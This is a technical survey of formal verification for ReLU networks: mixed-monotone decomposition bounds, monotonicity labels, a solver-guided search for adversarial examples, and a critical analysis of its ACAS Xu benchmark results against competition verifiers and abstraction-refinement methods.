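A function can have many decomposition functions, and some give much better bounds than others. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - |x - 1|$ for $x$ between 0 and 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Here are two ways to write it as a difference of increasing functions:

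| Decomposition of $f$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $x - 2\max(x-1, 0)$ | −2 | 2 |
| $\min(x, 1) - \max(x-1, 0)$ | −1 | 1 |

In the first row, $x$ keeps growing after the function starts to fall, so the other term has to cancel the extra growth. The bounds can't account for this cancellation because they evaluate the two terms at opposite ends of the interval.

Fingerhut and colleagues prove that however a function is written as a difference of increasing functions, the gap between the two bounds is at least the function's total variation. For a function of one input, the total variation is the sum of all its rises and falls. The total variation of $f$ is 2, so the gap in the second row is the smallest possible.

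The same cancellation loosens the bound in the running example. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, raising $x_3$ from 0 to 1 first raises the margin by 0.5 and then lowers it by 1.5, for a total variation of 2. But $h_1$ rises by 2 and $h_2$ by 3, so the network's own decomposition gives a gap of 5. The best difference would count only the margin's rise of 0.5 from its starting value of −0.25, so its upper bound would be exactly 0.25. But to write that difference down, we'd need to know that the margin peaks at $x_3 = 0.25$, which is the point we are searching for.

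The problem is more general than this example. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (Abate, Dutreix and Coogan, 2020) proves that a tightest decomposition function exists for every system whose rate of change is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it can't vary arbitrarily fast. But evaluating this function requires solving an optimisation problem at each point. For a margin, the tightest possible value of $g(u, l)$ is the maximum of $m$ over the box, so computing it means solving the original problem.

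Some decomposition functions are easier to find. In Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018), in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*, the trick is to add a linear term that is just large enough to outweigh any slope of the wrong sign. If $m$ never falls faster than $a$ per unit of a single input, one can use

$$g(x, y) = m(x) + a(x - y).$$

Along $x_3$ in the running example, the margin's slope is always 2 or −2, so $a = 2$ and the upper bound is $-1.25 + 2 = 0.75$. This is closer to the true maximum than 1.75, but finding it required a bound on the slope. Yang and colleagues note that their construction replaces the problem of bounding a function with that of bounding its derivatives, which may be no easier. The construction also works for so many functions that we can infer little about how easy a function is to analyse from the fact that it has a decomposition function.

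*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) uses a similar correction for feedforward networks. The method bounds the slopes, evaluates two opposite corners of the box, and widens the result wherever a slope might have either sign. For a whole network, the slope bounds can be very wide. Applying the method one layer at a time keeps them narrower but ignores that the neurons share inputs. Because we can't know in advance which will work better, Meyer applies the method to every run of consecutive layers and keeps the tightest bounds. A network with seven layers of weights has 28 such runs.

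Yang and colleagues recommend another remedy: dividing the box and bounding each part separately. With the network's own decomposition, dividing the range of $x_3$ into eight equal parts lowers the highest upper bound from 1.75 to 0.5, and sixteen parts lower it to 0.375. This works well for one mixed input, but dividing each of five mixed inputs into eight parts gives 32,768 boxes, and even halving the range of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image gives about $10^{236}$.

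### Deciding whether a mixed input is truly monotone

Some mixed inputs are still monotone, and finding them would shrink the search. But no fast test is likely to find them all, because deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. For a problem in co-NP, a "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. If the problem is also complete, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP and NP.

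*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves this for a general form of monotonicity. It tests whether a network is monotone by giving one copy a lower input and another copy a higher input, then checking whether the higher input can ever produce a lower output. Proving that it can requires only the state of every ReLU in both copies, because the remaining conditions are then linear and quick to check.

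Since Wurm's hardness result covers single inputs, any fast labelling method that never gives a wrong label must miss some monotone inputs, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

Slower methods can recover some of the missing labels. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) compute the smallest slope a network can have within a box of inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope with respect to an input is found by multiplying each active neuron's weight from that input by its weight to the output, then adding the products. They represent each ReLU's state with a 0-or-1 variable and find the smallest slope with a mixed integer programming solver. If it is at least zero, the output never falls as the input rises within the box.

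This check takes the sizes of the weights into account. For $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the slope is 2 when the neurons are active and 0 when they aren't, so $x$ would get the label inc, which the signs alone couldn't give it. For $x_3$ in the running example, the slope can be 2 or −2, so no method could give it a label that holds over the whole box.

The solver becomes impractical at around a thousand ReLUs, although it can stop early once it has shown that the smallest slope isn't negative. For deeper networks, the paper checks two layers at a time, which is quicker but fails on networks that are monotone as a whole without being monotone in every pair of layers.

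Spot checks cannot prove that a network is monotone. In the same paper's network trained on criminal risk scores, the output looked monotone when any one of four features changed at a chosen data point, but changing several of them together revealed a violation.

### Fewer mixed inputs, fewer dimensions

To prove hardness, Wurm turns a logical formula into a network that counts the formula's true clauses. Each variable has its own input, and a clause is true if at least one of its terms is. If a variable never appears negated, setting it to true can't make any clause false, so we can fix it immediately, just as we fix an inc input at its upper limit. The difficulty comes from variables that appear both negated and unnegated, because setting them either way makes some terms true and others false.

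The signs of the weights don't distinguish these cases. Wurm's network counts each clause at most once by using $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ and then stays at 1. This function never decreases, but it has paths of both signs, so the labelling pass marks even the easy variables as mixed.

When the pass finds labels, the remaining search can be much easier. In a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs and a single mixed input, each ReLU switches on or off at no more than one value of the mixed input once the other inputs are fixed. The margin is therefore made of at most 51 straight pieces, and its maximum is at one of their ends. In the running example, the only points to check are 0, 0.25 and 1.

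With $k$ mixed inputs, each ReLU switches along a flat boundary that divides the remaining box in two. Together, $n$ such boundaries create at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \cdots + \binom{n}{k}$$

regions, and the margin is linear within each. For 50 ReLUs, this gives 1,276 regions with two mixed inputs and about 2.4 million with five. With 50 or more mixed inputs, the limit reaches $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, and every combination of ReLU states may be possible.

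Additional hidden layers can bend the boundaries and create many more regions. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so its search has at most five dimensions even if all the inputs are mixed. But the margin can still change direction many times within that space.

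## A search procedure built on the labels

The labels give the best value of every inc and dec input, but the mixed inputs still need values. Chauhan and colleagues choose these with Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft that can also maximise a quantity. Encoding the whole network for Z3 would be as slow as ordinary complete verification, so they encode only the first hidden layer. They expect the margin to be high when the inc neurons in that layer are high and the dec neurons are low.

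### The algorithm

The search has five steps:

1. Label the network from the output back to the inputs, splitting mixed hidden neurons but leaving mixed inputs unsplit.
2. Set every inc input to its upper limit and every dec input to its lower limit.
3. Ask Z3 for values of the mixed inputs, within their intervals, that maximise
$$Q = \sum_{\text{inc}} n \;-\; \sum_{\text{dec}} n,$$
where the sums run over the neurons $n$ of the first hidden layer.
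4. Run the full network on the resulting input. If the decision changes, return that input.
5. Otherwise, add constraints to the query and go back to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, stop and return "unknown".

After each failure, a blocking constraint forbids the exact input that failed. Each neuron in the first layer also gets a soft constraint. An inc neuron should be at least as high as it was at the failed input, and a dec neuron should be no higher. Z3 may break soft constraints if necessary. Bjørner and Phan explain in *νZ* that each soft constraint has a weight, which is 1 by default, and that the solver tries to satisfy a set with the largest total weight.

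Every input the algorithm returns is a real adversarial example, because the algorithm tests it on the original network. A result of "unknown" means only that the search stopped without finding one. If no input is mixed, the first attempt settles the question for that rival, but the published algorithm has no step that reports a proof.

### With and without the ReLU

In their worked example, Chauhan and colleagues compute $Q$ from the neurons' values before the ReLU. We can try this on the running example, where the labels set $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The sum inside the inc neuron $h_1$ is then $1 + 2x_3$, and the sum inside the dec neuron $h_2$ is $4x_3 - 1$, so

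$$Q = (1 + 2x_3) - (4x_3 - 1) = 2 - 2x_3.$$

This is highest at $x_3 = 0$, where the margin is −0.25, so the first attempt fails. If $Q$ includes the ReLUs, it becomes

$$Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 2x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_3 - 1),$$

which peaks at $x_3 = 0.25$. The margin there is +0.25, so the first attempt finds an adversarial example.

The two versions disagree because lowering $x_3$ from 0.25 to 0 takes the sum inside $h_2$ from 0 to −1. Without the ReLU, this decrease counts as a gain of 1 in $Q$. But $h_2$ actually outputs zero in both cases, so the margin gains nothing from it. Lowering $x_3$ also reduces $h_1$.

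The first query leaves out the ReLUs, so $Q$ is linear and its maximum over the box is at a corner, which we can find without a solver. For each mixed input, we add up its weights to inc neurons and subtract its weights to dec neurons. We set the input to its upper limit if the result is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. For $x_3$ the result is 2 − 4 = −2, so we set it to its lower limit. This attempt fails in the running example because no corner is adversarial.

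With the ReLUs included, Z3 has to work through cases. According to Bjørner and Phan, it picks a set of linear conditions that is enough to make the whole formula true, maximises the objective under those conditions, and then looks for a solution with a higher value. It stops when there is none. In the running example, it might start with $h_2$ inactive, so $x_3$ is at most 0.25 and $Q = 1 + 2x_3$. The highest value is 1.5, at $x_3 = 0.25$. With $h_2$ active, $Q = 2 - 2x_3$ never exceeds 1.5, so the search stops.

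The search succeeds here largely because the example is simple. The network has one hidden layer, and its two neurons have weights 1 and −1 to the margin, so when $Q$ includes the ReLUs, it equals the margin plus 1.25.

### After a failed attempt

The blocking constraint makes Z3 return a different input, but it can be almost the same as the old one. The version without ReLUs failed at $x_3 = 0$. Once that point is blocked, $2 - 2x_3$ has no maximum, because for every positive $x_3$ there is a smaller one with a higher $Q$. According to Microsoft's *Arithmetical Optimization*, part of the Z3 guide, the solver expresses such limits with infinitesimals, which are smaller than any positive real number.

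The network can only run on an ordinary number, so the outcome depends on which one the solver picks for $x_3$. The attempt succeeds at $x_3 = 0.2$, where the margin is 0.15, but fails at $x_3 = 0.01$, where the margin is −0.23. If the solver keeps picking values close to zero, it can use all its rounds (80 in the prototype) without getting past 0.125, where the adversarial examples begin.

A search could block a neighbourhood instead of a point. If it blocked every value less than 0.1 away from a failed $x_3$, it would try 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and succeed on the third attempt. However, it could miss an adversarial example inside a blocked neighbourhood unless it first proves that there are none.

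The soft constraints are meant to keep the first-layer neurons at least as favourable as they were at the failed input. Chauhan and colleagues make them soft to avoid restricting the search too much. In fact, strict constraints would rule out every adversarial example.

To see why, suppose the first attempt reached the highest possible $Q$, and that some other allowed input satisfies all the soft constraints. Its inc neurons are at least as high as before and its dec neurons are no higher, so its $Q$ is at least as high. $Q$ can't be higher, so every neuron in the first layer has the same value as before. The later layers then receive the same values, so the margin doesn't change. Any adversarial example must therefore break at least one soft constraint.

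The order of the objectives also matters. According to Microsoft's *Combining Objectives*, Z3 by default solves for objectives in the order the user declares them. Algorithm 1 puts $Q$ into the query before any soft constraints, so by default the soft constraints only help to choose among inputs with equal $Q$.

In the running example, the order makes no difference. After the failure at $x_3 = 0$, one soft constraint is that the sum inside $h_1$ be at least 1, which is true throughout the interval. The other is that the sum inside $h_2$ be at most −1, which is true only at the blocked point.

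### Equal weights can point the wrong way

$Q$ gives every neuron the same importance, although some affect the margin far more than others. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, an inc neuron with the value $3x$, a dec neuron with the value $x$, and the margin

$$m = 3x - 10x + 1.$$

The search starts at $x = 0.5$, where the margin is −2.5. The objective is $Q = 3x - x = 2x$, so Z3 raises $x$ to 1 and the margin falls to −6. The adversarial examples are at the other end of the interval, where $x < 1/7$. Including the ReLUs doesn't help, because neither sum is ever negative.

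The unweighted sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cv) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing what the network computes. If we do this to the dec neuron with $c = 10$, its value becomes $10x$ and its weight to the margin becomes −1. The labels and the margin stay the same, but $Q$ becomes $3x - 10x = -7x$, so Z3 lowers $x$ to 0 and immediately finds an adversarial example.

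So the search can move in opposite directions on two networks that compute the same function and have the same labels. The labels stay the same because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know a good objective, but note that Algorithm 1 works with any other. They propose combining the labels with a measure of each neuron's importance. For a network with one hidden layer, the outgoing weights are the right measure, because they make $Q$ equal to the margin up to a constant. In a deeper network, the importance of a first-layer neuron depends on which later ReLUs are active, so it can vary across the box. Gradients and bounds can supply approximate weights.

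### Split neurons cancel out

Splitting creates a more serious problem for the objective. The two copies of a mixed neuron always have the same value $v$. The inc copy adds $v$ to $Q$ and the dec copy subtracts it:

$$v - v = 0.$$

The mixed neuron therefore does not influence the search, however strongly it affects the margin. If the first layer consists only of such pairs, $Q$ is zero everywhere, and Z3 can return any input in the box.

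The result can depend on how one splits the neuron. For the earlier example neuron with outgoing weights 2, 4 and −1, the single-step split gives one inc copy and one dec copy, which cancel. The two-round split of Elboher and colleagues gives one inc copy and two dec copies, which contribute $v - v - v = -v$ to $Q$, so the search now tries to lower the neuron. That happens to be reasonable here if all three later neurons matter equally, but the −1 in front of $v$ comes from counting copies, regardless of the weights' sizes.

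If every neuron in the second hidden layer is mixed, the inc and dec copies of each first-layer neuron cancel completely under both ways of splitting. Each second-layer neuron has both inc and dec copies, so a first-layer neuron connected to it by a positive or negative weight needs a copy of each kind. Under the scheme of Elboher and colleagues, a first-layer neuron with weights of both signs gets two inc copies and two dec copies, which add up to zero.

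This is probably the normal case in a dense network, because mixing spreads backwards. In an ACAS Xu network, a single mixed neuron in the fifth hidden layer makes $Q$ constant in the first hidden layer and leaves no inputs that the labels can fix.

The soft constraints don't repair this, and may make it worse. Suppose a neuron with one inc copy and one dec copy had the value $v$ at the failed input. The constraint on the inc copy requires a value of at least $v$, and the constraint on the dec copy requires at most $v$. If the neuron's value rises or falls, exactly one constraint holds, but if it stays the same, both hold. The solver can therefore satisfy more soft constraints by keeping first-layer neurons at the values that have just failed. The gain is usually small. With five input variables and 50 neurons in general position, a new input can leave at most four of the neurons' sums unchanged.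 But the query contains no other reason to prefer one input over another.

Chauhan and colleagues don't say how their prototype handles the cancellation. If it follows the published description literally, it effectively runs a network like this one on a series of inputs that Z3 picks with almost no guidance from the labels. Such a search can still succeed when adversarial examples fill a large part of the box, so success alone would not show that the labels helped.

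Unequal weights would prevent the cancellation. If the inc copy had weight $a$ and the dec copy had weight $b$, together they would contribute $(a - b)v$. The search would then raise the neuron when its helpful effects seemed larger and lower it when its harmful effects seemed larger. The search therefore needs a measure of importance to get any direction from a mixed neuron.

### Moving the objective towards the output

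Chauhan and colleagues also outline a complete version of the method. It starts by trying the query for the first hidden layer for a fixed number of rounds. If that fails, it encodes the network up to the second hidden layer, maximises $Q$ over the neurons there, and continues layer by layer to the output.

With a single rival class, $Q$ at the output layer is the margin. The query at this layer contains the whole network, so its result is final for that rival.

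With several rivals, the sum can mislead. Suppose the current class has a score of 1 at two different inputs. At the first, two rivals both score 0.9, so $Q = 0.8$. At the second, they score 1.1 and 0, so $Q = 0.1$. $Q$ is higher at the first input, where the decision doesn't change, than at the second, which is adversarial. Using a separate query for each rival avoids this problem.

The complete, layer-by-layer search can be faster than existing methods that encode the full network only if it finds an adversarial example before its last query. In an ACAS Xu network, the query for the first layer involves at most 50 ReLUs, each further layer adds 50 more, and the last query, for the output, involves all 300. Chauhan and colleagues say this last query is no better than the existing methods.

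Moving one layer closer to the output doesn't always improve the objective. Take one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers. The first has an inc neuron with the value $3x$ and a dec neuron with the value $x$. The second has an inc neuron that copies the $3x$ and a dec neuron that multiplies the $x$ by 10. The margin is

$$m = 5 \cdot 3x - 10x - 2 = 5x - 2,$$

which is positive when $x$ is above 0.4. In the first layer, $Q = 3x - x = 2x$, so Z3 picks $x = 1$ and finds an adversarial example. In the second, $Q = 3x - 10x = -7x$, so it picks $x = 0$ and fails. Only the objective at the output is sure to agree with the margin.

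Cancellation makes the early queries even less useful. If the signs in an ACAS Xu network were random, the copies would almost certainly cancel in all of the first five hidden layers. Only the sixth layer never needs splitting, and its query already involves the 250 ReLUs before it. The first query to give the search a direction would therefore take nearly as much work as encoding the whole network.

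Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, use another method to move the problem towards the input. They first look for a patch, a small change to the weights that alters the network's output, and then look for a change to the input that has the same effect. They point out that a patch to the first layer of weights is easy to turn into a change of input, because this only requires solving linear equations. But it is hard to find such a patch, since the solver generally needs an encoding of the entire network. The equations may also have no exact solution when the first layer has more neurons than there are inputs, for the same reason that hidden neurons can't all reach their best values at once.

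### When to move to the next layer

The layer-by-layer version moves on from each layer after a fixed number of rounds. Chauhan and colleagues would prefer necessary and sufficient conditions for moving on, but leave finding them to future work. Later research on preimages offers a possible way to find them. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce an output in that set, so the adversarial examples for one rival are the preimage of the positive margins.

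Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, compute two approximations of a preimage. The under-approximation contains only inputs that belong to the preimage, so being in it is a sufficient condition. The over-approximation contains all of the preimage, so being in it is a necessary one. To compute them, they replace each ReLU that might change state with straight lines above and below it. If its sum $s$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

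$$\alpha s \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(s) \;\le\; \frac{u(s - l)}{u - l}$$

for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

In the running example, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, only $h_2$ can change state. Its sum is $4x_3 - 1$, which lies between −1 and 3. The bounds on $h_2$ give bounds on the margin:

| Bound used for $h_2$ | Resulting bound on the margin | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, $\alpha = 0$ | at most $2x_3 - 0.25$ | adversarial only if $x_3 > 0.125$ |
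| Lower, $\alpha = 1$ | at most $0.75 - 2x_3$ | adversarial only if $x_3 < 0.375$ |
| Upper | at least $-0.25 - x_3$ | confirms no adversarial example |

The first two rows together give exactly the interval that contains the adversarial examples. They rule out every $x_3$ up to 0.125, while the blocking constraint of Algorithm 1 ruled out only $x_3 = 0$. They aren't enough to show that any point in the interval is adversarial, and the third row is too loose to show it. But if we divide the range at 0.25, where $h_2$ switches on, the ReLU is linear on each side, so the bounds become exact and the under-approximation is also the interval from 0.125 to 0.375.

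Zhang and colleagues refine their approximations by repeatedly dividing the box in this way, either at a value of an input or at the point where a ReLU switches. Dividing until the approximations are exact is impractical for large networks. They aim for approximations whose total volume is close to that of the true preimage. An attack, however, needs only one adversarial example, and a region that contains one may be too small to affect the volume much.

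A layer-by-layer search could use these bounds by treating the values of a hidden layer as the inputs to the rest of the network. In the running example, the necessary conditions at the first hidden layer are that the sum inside $h_1$ exceeds 1.25 and exceeds the sum inside $h_2$ by more than 1.25. If no allowed input could meet the necessary conditions, the search could stop without encoding any later layers. If an allowed input met a sufficient condition, it would be adversarial, and the search could also stop. Otherwise, the search would move to the next layer.

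## Tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks

On ACAS Xu, Chauhan and colleagues' label-guided search found almost as many adversarial examples as two established verifiers and took less time. But their test can't show whether the labels were the reason, and later results suggest that most of these adversarial examples are easy to find without labels.

### The networks and their safety properties

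An ACAS Xu network advises an aircraft on how to turn to avoid another, the intruder. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles for the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. ACAS Xu uses 45 such networks for different situations, each with six dense hidden layers of 50 ReLUs.

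Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks. Each consists of a box of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet everywhere in the box. Under Property 2, for example, when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft itself, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score, which would make it the worst choice. Searching for a violation, an input that breaks a property, is the same problem as searching for an adversarial example, but the box can be much larger than the range of tiny changes to one input. Property 2's box includes intruders in any direction and on any heading.

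In the annual verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. A limit of 116 seconds per instance keeps the total time under six hours.

### The 2022 test

Chauhan and colleagues ran a Python prototype on the same 186 instances with the same time limit. The prototype used only the first-layer query, with at most 80 rounds per instance. They compared it with the 2021 competition versions of two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou. α,β-CROWN, which won that year, bounds a network's outputs with linear functions and divides the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. Marabou is based on SMT solving. Each instance ran on a single processor core.

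The table gives the number of violations each tool found and its total running time.

| Property | Instances | Prototype | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 in 83.78 s | 0 in 63.56 s | 0 in 648.94 s |
| 2 | 45 | 34 in 29.69 s | 38 in 425.82 s | 35 in 1,489.19 s |
| 3 | 45 | 3 in 83.42 s | 3 in 93.26 s | 3 in 306.31 s |
| 4 | 45 | 3 in 83.07 s | 3 in 11.74 s | 3 in 95.39 s |
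| 5 to 10 | 6 | 0 in 11.76 s | 0 in 578.19 s | 0 in 526.74 s |
| Total | 186 | 40 in 291.72 s | 44 in 1,172.57 s | 41 in 3,066.57 s |

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best current verifiers settle all 186 instances, 47 of which contain violations. Judging by the order of their results, 39 of these violations concern property 2, three concern property 3, three concern property 4, and two are among the last six instances. The prototype therefore missed five violations of property 2 and both in the last six instances.

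Of the search's 40 successes, 34 come from property 2, so the test mostly measures how well the search works on one region of inputs. The six violations of properties 3 and 4 were probably easy to find, since a simple gradient attack found each of them in less than 0.3 seconds in 2026.

### What the running times compare

Chauhan and colleagues describe their prototype as about 75% faster than α,β-CROWN and 90% faster than Marabou. These figures come from total running times, which include time the two verifiers spent trying to prove instances safe, a task the prototype never attempts.

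Even so, α,β-CROWN was faster on properties 1 and 4. It took 63.56 seconds for all 45 instances of property 1, less than the time limit for a single instance, so none can have timed out. The prototype took 83.78 seconds and returned "unknown" for all 45.

The prototype's lead over α,β-CROWN comes almost entirely from property 2 and the last six instances. α,β-CROWN spent 578 seconds on those six, about half of its total time, while the prototype gave up on each after about two seconds. Neither tool found the two violations among them.

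The fairer comparison covers only the 40 instances where the prototype found a violation. The prototype took 9.2 seconds in total on these, α,β-CROWN took 13.9 and Marabou took 799.7. The prototype therefore took about a third less time than α,β-CROWN, a difference of 0.12 seconds per instance. A gap this small could come from the time needed to start the software or load a network. Start-up times in the 2025 competition ranged from 0.9 to 14.2 seconds, depending on the tool, and the organisers correct for them.

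This comparison still favours the prototype, because it leaves out every violation that only the other tools found. The single core also put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because it is designed to run many calculations at once on a graphics processor.

### Did the labels help?

Chauhan and colleagues attribute the speed to the query's small size. That advantage doesn't depend on the labels, so a query of the same size with a different objective could be just as fast.

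The running times also suggest that the successful searches were short. The 146 instances without a success took about 1.9 seconds each. If the prototype used all 80 rounds on them, a round took at most 24 milliseconds. At that pace, the average successful search, which lasted 0.23 seconds, took no more than about ten rounds.

The search may also have had few or no labels to use. Neurons in the last hidden layer always get a label when there is a single rival advisory, but Property 2 compares "clear of conflict" with all four others, so each of these neurons has five outgoing edges whose signs must agree. If the signs were random, all five would agree for only 1 neuron in 16, and about 47 of the 50 would be mixed. All five inputs would then be mixed too, and the copies in the first hidden layer would cancel out, leaving Z3 with almost no guidance from the labels.

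Even without guidance, a search can find a violation in 80 attempts. If violations fill 5% of the box, 80 random inputs have a 98% chance of including at least one, and the chance is still 55% if they fill only 1%.

ACAS Xu would be a weak test of the labels even if every input had a label. A box with five inputs has only 32 corners, and a full set of labels would identify one of them. Running these small networks on all 32 corners would find the same one in almost no time. Labels could save far more work on images, where there are too many corners to try, but dense image networks are also unlikely to have labelled inputs.

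One could test whether the labels helped by rerunning the prototype with the labels shuffled, or with no objective, and counting the violations. Random sampling and a gradient attack would show how hard the instances are. Chauhan and colleagues include none of these comparisons, and they don't report how many inputs received a label or how many rounds each success took.

A newer benchmark may help show whether these inputs can be labelled at all. The 2026 competition included 50 instances called "monotonic ACAS Xu", and four verifiers found violations in all 50. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the benchmark. If it checks whether an output moves in only one direction as an input rises, the networks are not monotone in the ways it tested, and no method could correctly label them as monotone in those ways.

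### Simple searches on the same instances

The 2026 competition supplies some of the missing baselines, although on different hardware. The table sets them beside the 2022 results.

| Tool | How it looks for violations | Found, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2022) | first-layer query, up to 80 inputs | 40 |
| Marabou (2021 version) | SMT solving on the whole network | 41 |
| α,β-CROWN (2021 version) | linear bounds and case division | 44 |
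| SuperSimple (2026) | projected gradient descent | 38 |
| SobolBox (2026) | evenly spread samples, then optimisation | 42 |
| NNV (2026) | simulated inputs, then set-based analysis | 47 |
| α,β-CROWN (2026) | linear bounds and case division | 47 |

The most informative comparison is with SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and so uses neither the weights nor any labels. It first tests sample points spread evenly over the input box, then searches around the most promising ones. It found two more violations than the prototype, typically in less than half a second, though it ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors.

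SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool written as a baseline. Its gradient attack found two fewer violations than the prototype, so the label-guided search ranks between a sampling method and a gradient method. SuperSimple found 81% of the violations but proved only 39% of the safe instances, which shows that finding violations is the easier part of this benchmark.

NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of inputs and uses a slower analysis only if none of them is a violation. It took between 7 and 9 seconds on nearly all the violations, whether they were easy or hard for the other tools to find, which suggests that the first step was enough.

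A few violations are harder to find. On two instances of property 2, SobolBox, SuperSimple and n2v, a third tool that uses gradient attacks, all failed, while α,β-CROWN succeeded in less than half a second. Good information about directions could help on instances like these, but the 2022 results give only totals for each property, so we can't tell whether the prototype solved them.

### Current verifiers

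The 2021 versions of α,β-CROWN and Marabou are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 instances. In 2026, α,β-CROWN did so again, as did PyRAT and Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent. α,β-CROWN took about 0.3 seconds per violation in almost every case. An incomplete search that finds 40 of the 47 violations would now have to be much faster than that to be worth running first on this benchmark.

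These tools combine the search for violations with the search for a proof. α,β-CROWN computes bounds for many parts of the problem at once, and since 2025 it has removed regions of the box that its bounds show to be safe. CORA repeatedly tightens a set that encloses all the unsafe inputs, much like an over-approximated preimage. None of the teams' descriptions in the 2026 report mentions inc and dec labels.

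Marabou remains much slower on these networks, but its results show how much search order can matter. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) ran it on 170 instances of properties 1 to 4, with one processor and a one-hour limit per instance. They varied only the rule for choosing which ReLU to split next into its active and inactive cases. With the weakest rule, Marabou found 23 violations and timed out on 63 instances. With a rule they trained by reinforcement learning, it found 42 and timed out on 23, but it still averaged more than eleven minutes per instance, counting each timeout as an hour. The prototype's large lead over Marabou in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that the prototype would beat a fast verifier.

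### A later method based on weight changes

The prototype did not enter the 2025 or 2026 competition. One of its authors, Kumar Madhukar, later worked on the patching method of Khan and colleagues, which turns a change to the weights into a change to the input. To avoid encoding the whole network at once, Khan and colleagues first patch a middle layer. They then drop the layers after the patch and use the values it produces as the target for the layers before it. They repeat this until the patch is in the first layer.

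They tested this method on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on ACAS Xu, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 2022 figures.

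## Searching a smaller network of merged neurons

Chauhan and colleagues' search never proves that no adversarial example exists. Elboher and colleagues introduced the labels for a merging method that can prove this, because the smaller network's output is never below the original's.

### The merge rule

Elboher and colleagues merge two inc neurons in the same hidden layer into one. Each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two old weights from the same source, and each outgoing weight is the sum of the two old weights to the same target. Two dec neurons merge the same way, except that each incoming weight is the smaller of the two. Biases follow the same rule as incoming weights.

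The rule works because the values arriving from an earlier hidden layer are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so larger weights never give a smaller sum. The new inc neuron's value is therefore at least as high as either old neuron's. Adding the outgoing weights has the same effect as raising both old neurons to that value, and raising an inc neuron never lowers the output. For dec neurons, the new value is no higher than either old one, and lowering a dec neuron never lowers the output either.

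In the first hidden layer, the inputs may be negative, and a larger weight then gives a smaller product. If the input region is a box, we can fix this by measuring each input from its lower limit and adjusting the biases to compensate.

Only neurons with the same label can be merged. In the running example, a neuron that replaced both $h_1$ (inc) and $h_2$ (dec) would have to be at least as high as $h_1$ and no higher than $h_2$, which is impossible wherever $h_1$ is higher than $h_2$.

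Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule with three inc neurons that share two non-negative inputs:

| Neuron | Weight from $x_1$ | Weight from $x_2$ | Value at $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| $v_2$ | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| $v_3$ | 2 | −3 | 2 |

Their outgoing weights add up to 12. If each is 4, the output at $(1, 0)$ is $4 + 16 + 8 = 28$. Merging $v_1$ and $v_2$ gives a neuron with incoming weights 4 and −1 and outgoing weight 8, which raises the output to $8 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 2 = 40$. Merging $v_3$ as well raises it to $12 \cdot 4 = 48$.

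Merging $v_1$ and $v_3$ first would have been more accurate. Their merged neuron has incoming weights 2 and −2, and the output is only 32. To find such pairs, Elboher and colleagues compute the largest difference between matching incoming weights for each pair, then merge the pair with the smallest value. This value is 3 for $v_1$ and $v_2$, 2 for $v_2$ and $v_3$, and 1 for $v_1$ and $v_3$.

They also require merged neurons to have outgoing weights of the same sign, so full merging leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer. Splitting the mixed neurons first expands an ACAS Xu network from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200, by their count. Merging can then shrink it to 24.

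### The refinement loop

A network this small is quick to check but often too inaccurate to prove anything. Elboher and colleagues therefore start small and restore detail only where they need it:

1. Label the neurons, split the mixed ones, and merge.
2. Run a complete verifier on the small network. If it finds no counterexample, the original network is safe too.
3. Otherwise, run the original network on the counterexample. If the property fails there as well, the counterexample is real.
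4. If the property holds there, the counterexample is spurious. Undo one or more merges and go back to step 2.

This method, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), was already well established in the verification of other systems.

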